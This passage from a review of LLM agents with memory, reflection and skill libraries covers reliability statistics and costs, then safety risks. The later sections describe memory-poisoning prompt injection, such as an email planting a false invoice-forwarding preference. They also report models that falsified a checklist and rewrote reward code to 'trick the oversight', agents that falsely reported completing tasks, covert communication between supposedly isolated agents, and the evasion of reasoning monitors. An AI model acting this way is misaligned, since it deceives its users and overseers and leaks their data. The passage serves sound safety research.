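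A skill library therefore suits an agent that handles the same kind of request every day, especially if a program can check the skills and someone removes or merges unneeded ones. For varied problems like LEGO-Prover's, *p* is close to zero, and the tokens are better used on more attempts. A skill that saves no tokens can still be worth having if it supplies knowledge the model lacks, as the flood-risk instructions did.

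## Consistency and cost across repeated runs

A stored skill saves money only if the agent later uses it to complete many tasks. None of the four 2023 papers measured how often its agent would succeed over repeated runs of the same task, or how much each success cost.

| System | Repeated runs | Spread of results | Cost | Computation for baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents | One two-day simulation | None between simulations | Thousands of dollars | Same stored memories; calls not counted |
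| CAMEL | One conversation for each of 200 tasks | None | No figure | One call per task |
| Reflexion | One score per main result | Only for StarChat-beta (eight runs) | No figure | Retries for games and questions; one draft for programs |
| Voyager | Three | Given for numbers of iterations | Only that GPT-4 cost 15 times as much as GPT-3.5 | Same number of iterations, not tokens |

Three runs are too few to establish a success rate. Voyager made a diamond tool in one of three runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the success rate from about 1% to 91%. Even three successes out of three are compatible with a true rate as low as 29%. CAMEL's 200 tasks are enough to estimate an average, but they don't show whether its two agents would do equally well on the same task a second time.

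*ReflexGrad* (2025) notes that agent papers still often report a single score from one model and one seed (the number that sets a program's random choices). Its tables include the number of calls per task, and its ALFWorld scores for an agent using only Reflexion have a spread of about two points.

### Success once and success every time

More attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@k) but lower the chance that all of them do. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each of *k* independent attempts, all *k* succeed with probability *p*ᵏ.

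An agent that succeeds half the time has a 99.98% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of completing eight tasks in a row (0.9⁸). To have a 90% chance of completing all eight, it would need to succeed 98.7% of the time.

The chance of at least one success matters to someone who can recognise a good result and discard the rest, such as a mathematician with a proof checker, but a company whose agent issues refunds without supervision needs to know the chance of succeeding every time. τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents that shares three authors with Reflexion, uses this stricter measure, written pass^k.

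An average score doesn't determine how many tasks an agent will solve at least once over repeated attempts, or how many it will solve every time. Suppose one agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both average 50%. After 12 attempts at each task, the first agent has still solved only half of them, while the second has solved nearly all of them at least once and almost none every time. Measuring this difference requires repeated attempts at the same tasks.

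### Reflexion's ALFWorld curve

The ALFWorld curve that Shinn and colleagues plot counts a task as solved from its first success onwards, so it can't fall. An agent with a 25% chance on every trial would also reach 97% after 12 trials, without learning anything:

1 − 0.75¹² = 0.97

The baseline's plateau at about 75% suggests that the lessons helped, but the height of the curve doesn't show how dependable the agent had become. Shinn and colleagues could have measured this by resetting each room after a success and running the agent several more times with the same lessons.

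The curve also doesn't show how much work each solved task took. A task solved on the twelfth trial, which may have taken more than 300 actions and 11 written lessons, counts as much as one solved on the first.

### Why conversations get expensive

For each new message in a conversation, the program has to send the model everything written so far. If a conversation has *n* messages of *L* tokens each, the first call rereads no messages, the second rereads one, and the last rereads n − 1. The total input is

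L × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)) = L × n(n − 1)/2

If each call resends all earlier messages, a conversation of 40 messages of 200 tokens each uses 200 × 780, or 156,000, input tokens, although the conversation is only 8,000 tokens long. Doubling the length to 80 messages raises the input to 632,000 tokens, about four times as much. The opening instructions add a fixed amount to every call.

CAMEL capped conversations at 40 messages, but gpt-3.5-turbo's window of about 4,000 tokens could hold that many only if they averaged fewer than 100 tokens each. At 200 tokens per message, a conversation of 14 messages, close to CAMEL's average, uses about 18,000 input tokens in total because each call resends the earlier messages.

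The other three designs partly avoid this growth by limiting what goes into each prompt, so their costs are closer to proportional to the number of calls. However, Reflexion's prompts still include a growing history within each trial.

### The 2024 retest of coding agents

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues tested whether elaborate coding agents were worth their cost. They ran Reflexion, LDB and LATS five times each on all 164 HumanEval problems. LDB debugs programs that fail their tests, and LATS also explores alternative versions of a program.

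Three simpler methods served as baselines for these agents. "Retry" runs GPT-4 up to five times and stops when a program passes the example tests supplied with the problem. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the temperature, so that later attempts vary more. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and switches to a more expensive one after each failure.

| Method | Average score (range over five runs) | Cost per run of 164 problems |
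|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one answer | 89.6% (87.8–90.9) | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% (91.4–92.7) | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% (92.1–93.9) | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0% (84.1–85.4) | $0.27 |
| Reflexion, GPT-4 | 87.8% (86.0–90.9) | $3.90 |
| LDB, GPT-4 | 93.3% (92.1–94.5) | $6.36 |
| LATS, GPT-4 | 88.0% (82.3–91.5) | $134.50 |

Reflexion cost twice as much as a single GPT-4 answer and scored slightly lower. LDB cost 2.6 times as much as warming and did no better, while LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and did worse.

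These results come from an April 2024 version of GPT-4, which might have needed less help than the original. But Reflexion did even worse when Kapoor and colleagues repeated the test with the June 2023 version. It scored 80.2% and cost $8.29, while a single answer scored 86.5% and cost $2.94, and warming scored 90.6% and cost $3.88.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages Reflexion. Kapoor and colleagues kept the settings in its published code, which allowed two iterations, while retry and warming could make five attempts. Reflexion also wrote its own tests, which can reject correct programs, whereas the simpler methods used the tests supplied with each problem. The retest therefore doesn't isolate the value of written lessons, but it does show that someone who already has a few example tests should try plain retries first. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear whether reflection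 and debugging help with code, and that they may be more useful on harder problems.

A single score is also weak evidence, because scores varied between runs by more than nine points for LATS and almost five for Reflexion. The 91.0% in the original Reflexion paper is higher than any of its ten runs in the retest, and the paper's 80.1% for plain GPT-4 is lower than any of that baseline's ten runs. The model versions and the set of problems differed, so this doesn't prove that the original scores were wrong. Without repeated runs in 2023, it's impossible to tell how much of the reported 11-point gain was due to chance.

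Spending more on an agent's design can also make it cheaper to use. On HotpotQA, Kapoor and colleagues searched for combinations of prompts and examples that were both accurate and short. With GPT-3.5, this cut the cost per question by 53% with similar accuracy. The search cost $2.71, which the savings would repay after about 1,300 questions.

### The cost of testing agents

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) introduced a common system for measuring accuracy and cost together. Its 21,730 attempts, with nine models on nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000, or $1.84 per attempt. In most comparisons, models were less accurate when set to reason for longer.

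*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at about $800. Running all eight five times would cost about $4,000 per agent, which helps explain why researchers rarely report the spread of results.

Agents that cost more to run do often score higher. *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on designing specifications for real software projects, found a rank correlation of 0.80 between cost and score across 23 agents. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 0.447 out of 1, at its highest effort setting. At a lower setting, it scored 0.274 for $0.47 per task, which is 61% of the top score for a tenth of the price. As on the leaderboard, more reasoning effort didn't help every model.

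### Whether reliability has kept pace with capability

According to the best evidence up to mid-2026, reliability has risen much more slowly than accuracy. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over about two years, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 research and web-browsing tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, and ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were.

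One of their 12 measures is outcome consistency, the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1. Four successes in five runs score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

Outcome consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and the accuracy of the agents' confidence, improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behaviour is easier on τ-bench because its tasks are more structured.

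Agents can improve and still have low consistency, however, because failing a task in every run also counts as consistent. Suppose an old agent always solves 20 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 80, which gives it a consistency of 1. If a new agent always solves 60 tasks and solves the other 40 in three runs out of five, its consistency is only about 0.62, although it solves three times as many tasks every time. Agents may therefore complete more tasks dependably than they used to even if their consistency score is stagnant.

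Results on the other measures were mixed. Most models handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but rewording an instruction sharply lowered several models' scores on GAIA. Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately, but on GAIA they were no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. Their confidence therefore gave users little help in deciding which results to check. Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, with one agent program for each, and other programs might behave differently.

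Newer models are more dependable on simple questions, but they still make mistakes. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, without tools. If *c* of the six answers are right, the estimated chance that four answers drawn from them are all right is

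pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. A model with five right answers out of six scores 83% on a single try but only 5/15, or 33%, on this measure. Multiplying the results for the four variants gives the chance of getting all 16 answers in a family right.

| Measure | Five best models |
|---|---|
| A single answer is right | 96–98% |
| At least one of 16 answers in a family is right | 100% |
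| All 16 answers in a family are right | 80.5–92.4% (average 85.8%) |

The gap was much larger among weaker models. One of these models got at least one answer right in almost every family, but got all 16 right in only 18.6% of families.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these error rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary questions of the same difficulty. People answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time, but nobody tested them on repeated attempts or on the variants. The results come from one set of models at one time, so they can't show how quickly reliability is improving.

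The average of 85.8% is better than it may look. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right in only 61% of families (0.97¹⁶). The best models did much better, so their errors must be concentrated in a few families. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. Concentrated errors are easier to manage than scattered ones because a user can find them by repeated testing and send those tasks to a person.

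## Safety risks of memory, self-improvement and agent-to-agent messages

Repeated testing can show which tasks an agent fails by accident, but it is much less likely to reveal a failure that an attacker has planted for one occasion, or one that appears only after the agent has collected many memories. The four 2023 papers named several risks of this kind but did not measure any.

### Safety in the four papers

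Park and colleagues wrote the most about safety. They warned that users might grow attached to the characters or rely on them too much, and that a wrong inference about a user could do harm outside a game. They proposed that agents disclose that they are computer programs and avoid inappropriate behaviour, such as returning a user's confession of love. To discourage misinformation and tailored persuasion, they wanted platforms to log the agents' inputs and outputs. They also hoped that the effort of building such a system, which took them about a year, would deter some people, but this offers little protection now that agents write so much software.

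Generative Agents listed planted memories as a possible weakness but didn't test whether one could be planted. The closest it came was when conversations with other characters accidentally changed what one character, Isabella, said her interests were.

Of the four papers, only CAMEL includes data on harmful behaviour. Its Misalignment dataset simulates malicious uses of its two agents. In the published example, the assistant plays a hacker who helps the user, an artificial general intelligence, take control of the world. The assistant answers nine instructions without refusing any, and the conversation stops only because it reaches the token limit. The assistant's plans are mostly generic, and in the last three instructions the user asks it to limit the harm to humanity and to make the new regime ethical and accountable. Li and colleagues didn't measure how often the models refused, though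 they could easily have compared refusal rates with and without the prompt's line about declining immoral or illegal instructions.

Shinn and colleagues warned that Reflexion would also make agents more dangerous if misused. They suggested monitoring an agent's written reflections to check its intentions before it used a tool, but didn't try this. Wang and colleagues called Minecraft a safe and harmless environment and wrote that anyone applying Voyager to robots would have to add safety constraints.

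### Planted memories

An attacker can plant instructions in the emails or web pages that an agent reads. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, give the example of an email with a false statement that the user wants invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one that stores the false preference may leak every later invoice, long after the email has left its context window.

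Early studies assumed conditions that favoured the attacker. *AgentPoison* (2024) describes an attack that worked on three kinds of agent without retraining the model. MINJA, which works through ordinary queries, got its text into memory more than 95% of the time and succeeded about 70% of the time. According to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), those rates hold under idealised conditions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) similarly objects that such attackers need direct access to the memory store or the agent, which in practice would require the user's credentials.

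Yang and colleagues gave their attacker much less control, limited to one passage in one result that a tool returns. The agent then continues with ordinary tasks in office work, travel, banking or messaging. It starts each task with a fresh context window and whatever its memory system retrieves. The table shows results for five memory systems, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the model and 3 to 35 tasks in each run.

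| Memory system | Planted text stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Runs with a later harmful action | Same, after tailoring the text to the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 38.7% | 66.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 14.5% | 39.8% |

The last two columns count a run if the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later task, so longer runs had more chances to count. Before tailoring, the share of later tasks affected was lower, at 8% to 21%. That share is roughly

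b = r × a

where *r* is the share of later tasks in which the agent retrieves the planted text, and *a* is the share of those in which it acts on the text. For A-MEM, this is 0.898 × 0.234, or 0.21.

The systems differed mainly in retrieval. A-MEM searches notes of whole sessions, so it usually finds the planted text. Graphiti also keeps the full text, but its searches return short facts about how things are related, which often omit the planted text. Tailoring the text, by having another model revise it, mostly raised *a*, the share of retrievals the agent acted on. With Letta, this share rose from 24% to 64%.

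An agent can also copy planted text by following an instruction in it and then storing a record of what it did. The record makes the instruction start to look like established practice. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five systems.

Smallville's memory stream would probably do badly on such a test, because an alarming false story is likely to get a high importance rating and keep it.

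A fuller memory gave some protection. When Yang and colleagues first loaded about 50 harmless conversations into memory, agents did what the attacker wanted in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. Tests that begin with an empty memory may overstate the risk per task for an assistant that someone has used for months. The risk over a long period can still be high, since 45% of these runs with Memora included at least one harmful action.

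### Learning to exploit a score

An agent can also learn bad behaviour without an attacker. An agent that retries a task using lessons it wrote after earlier attempts, as Reflexion's does, may find a way to raise its score without doing what the user wanted. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking.

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, tested OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, gpt-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview. After each attempt, the program showed the model its score. If the score was too low, the program prompted the model to reflect on how to do better and then try again, with its earlier attempts and reflections still in context.

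In the main task, a busy user asks the model to confirm that everything on a checklist for an expensive experiment is done. Some items that the model was responsible for are unfinished. The model scores 1 if it makes the list look complete and −1 if it doesn't. gpt-4o-mini never falsified the list in 10,000 separate attempts, but with reflection it did so in 2% of runs. The rates for the other models rose from just above zero to as much as 97%, and the more capable models tended to discover sooner that they could falsify the list.

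Extra attempts alone can't explain the result for gpt-4o-mini. If a model never falsifies a list in 10,000 tries, its true rate is probably below 0.03%, and ten independent tries at that rate would produce a falsified list in at most 0.3% of runs. But the model both saw its score and wrote a reflection, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Testing the model with the score but no reflection would show how much writing the reflection mattered.

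McKee-Reid and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks also offered no honest way to score well. In ordinary work, an honest attempt usually earns some reward, so a model has less reason to look for a trick. The 97% is therefore evidence of what a model can find under strong pressure, but it doesn't measure how often a model would cheat in normal use. All four models date from 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

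The most serious trick available was to rewrite the code that calculates the reward. Reflection alone never led gpt-4o or gpt-4o-mini to do this. McKee-Reid and colleagues then fine-tuned gpt-4o-mini on its own high-scoring attempts. When those attempts came from runs with reflection, the model occasionally rewrote the reward code in two of three training runs. It never did so when trained on single attempts, but two of those three training runs ended early, so the comparison is uneven.

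The original Reflexion agent could have a milder form of the same problem when it wrote programs. If the tests it wrote for itself were faulty, a lesson about passing them could raise its score without giving the user a working program.

### Memories and skills that weaken safeguards

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that drift into harmful behaviour as they improve themselves. They found that safety training could become less effective as agents accumulated memories, and that agents introduced security flaws when they wrote and reused tools. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models of the time, had these problems too.

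This could happen without any change to the model's weights. Suppose a customer-service agent stores the cases customers rate highest, and customers give the best ratings when they get a refund. The program will then fill the prompt with examples of refunds, and the agent may grant one that the company's rules forbid. This can happen even if every stored refund was correct, because the program selects cases by rating.

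A skill library can accumulate risks in a similar way. Voyager stores a program once GPT-4 judges the task complete, but that check doesn't cover side effects. In Minecraft, a careless program might waste wood. On a company's computers, a program that shares a file by making the whole folder public would pass the same kind of check, and every later program that called it would repeat the mistake.

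Sharing skills spreads the risk to people who had no part in writing them. An agent that opens a public skill treats its contents as instructions. An attacker who publishes a harmful skill doesn't need to insert text into an agent's memory, because users install the skill themselves. Ordinary software has the same weakness. Yang and colleagues cite, among other incidents, a May 2026 report by the security company Socket on a cryptocurrency-stealing program that affected 34 packages in three public code collections. Skills that contain scripts could carry such a program, and even a text-only skill could tell an agent to install one.

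### Harmful messages between agents

CAMEL's prompts strongly encourage each model to go along with its partner. The prompts tell both models that they share a common interest, and tell the assistant that it must help. If an attacker changes one model's instructions, the other receives harmful text from an apparent collaborator.

Some evidence suggests that attacks on such systems work. The *Autonomous Agent Jailbreak* entry in the software vendor Promptfoo's catalogue of attacks lists CAMEL, ChatDev and MetaGPT, including versions running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as affected by a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules). The entry reports no independent reproduction. Another published attack targeted a system with task specifier, user and assistant roles like CAMEL's. The request was harmless, to design a website presenting a doctor's expertise, but the agents planned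 fabricated testimonials with fictitious photos.

Two agents can mislead only each other, but in a larger group a harmful instruction can spread from agent to agent. In Smallville, a false rumour could have spread the way Isabella's party invitation did.

Whether an instruction spreads depends on how many other agents each affected agent passes it to. In an invented example, each affected agent contacts four others, and 30% of those accept the instruction and pass it on. Each affected agent then affects 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 more on average, and the instruction can spread through the whole group. If a filter lowers the 30% to 20%, the average falls to 0.8 and the instruction tends to die out, after reaching 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents on average, including the first. A filter that misses many messages can therefore still be worth having in a group. It helps less if agents share a notebook or database,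 because a single entry can reach all of them at once.

Separating agents is a stronger defence if it prevents them from communicating. In its August 2026 *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR found that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had been communicating with one another.

### How much inspection can catch

The best safety argument for these designs is that people can read what the agents have learned. The agents' memories, lessons and JavaScript programs are text that someone can examine, correct or delete, whereas changes to a neural network's weights are very hard to interpret. In Smallville, an investigator could trace a false belief through a reflection's links to the conversation that started it.

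Filters based on this idea lower the measured rates. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents that got 91% to 97% of tasks right with a clean memory. Without a defence, poisoned memories pushed 55% to 67% of the agents' answers towards the attacker's target. A filter that sanitises memory cut this to 27%. With the filter, the simplest attacks succeeded 8% of the time and the most difficult ones 37%. Some attacks use several records that each look plausible and do harm only when the agent retrieves them together, so checking records one at a time can miss them.

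Stricter filters can block legitimate entries. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* reports that, in tests on agents that handle electronic health records, a badly set threshold either blocked every entry, leaving the agent without a working memory, or let subtle attacks through. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) identifies a more basic conflict: storing a lot and retrieving it readily helps agents with long tasks, but also gives attackers more openings. It also reports that existing defences against prompt injection cover only some attacks on memory.

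Yang and colleagues used a model to search memories for planted text, and the model could detect the text even after the memory system had rewritten it. But the model had been given information about what the attacker planted. Someone protecting a real agent has to pick out a false preference from thousands of genuine ones without that information.

Shinn and colleagues' proposal also depends on an agent's reflections revealing why it acts. Sometimes they do. In one of McKee-Reid and colleagues' transcripts, the fine-tuned gpt-4o-mini wrote that changing the reward code would "trick the oversight into giving me a higher score," which a monitor could easily have caught. However, the prompt included a statement that neither the user nor the training process could see this reasoning, and a model may write something else when its context indicates that someone will read its reasoning.

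McKee-Reid and colleagues also report that in many cases in the same experiments, the model's reasoning wasn't coherently deceptive, which made it much harder to judge. Sometimes the model tried to be helpful by completing the unfinished items, although the prompt said it was too late. A monitor that looked only for bad intentions could miss such a case.

Written explanations can be misleading even when nothing rewards deception. Cemri and colleagues often found that agents' actions didn't match their stated reasoning, and some of the Reflexion agent's lessons were about the wrong object. Screening the reflections could make them more misleading. If the program rejects an attempt because the reflection looks suspicious and tells the agent to try again, the agent gets feedback on how to write one that looks innocent.

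Stored programs are easier to check than lessons. A program does what its code specifies, so a reviewer who understands the code and the functions it calls has direct evidence of what it will do. A lesson affects behaviour only through the model, which may ignore or misread it. For actions that matter, such as sending an invoice to a new address, checking the action itself is safer than checking the agent's explanation of it.

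### Laboratory rates and real incidents

The attack rates in these studies apply only after an agent has come across the planted text, so the risk to a user also depends on how often that happens. If one task in 10,000 exposes an agent to planted text, and 30% of those exposures later cause harm, about three tasks in 100,000 will lead to harm. A company that runs a million tasks a day would have about 30 harmful cases a day. An attacker who knows which documents an agent reads can make exposure far more likely.

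*Agents of Chaos*, a study from February 2026, tests agents in a realistic deployment. It classes eight of its 16 case studies as harmful, and the problems include a partial system takeover. In several cases, agents reported completing a task when the system's state contradicted their reports. Case studies show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is.

Incidents have also occurred outside research. Yang and colleagues cite a February 2026 report in which Microsoft's security researchers describe people manipulating AI memory for profit, a practice the researchers call "AI Recommendation Poisoning". *When Agents Remember Too Much* cites incidents in which Meta's customer-support agents were manipulated with false or misleading information. The Meta cases are evidence that agents can be too trusting, but not that the false information stayed in their memory and affected later users.

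Incident reports rarely include the number of agents that read the same text and ignored it, so they can't be used to check the laboratory rates. For now, those rates are more useful for choosing between designs, such as Graphiti's retrieval and A-MEM's, than for predicting how many people an attack will harm.
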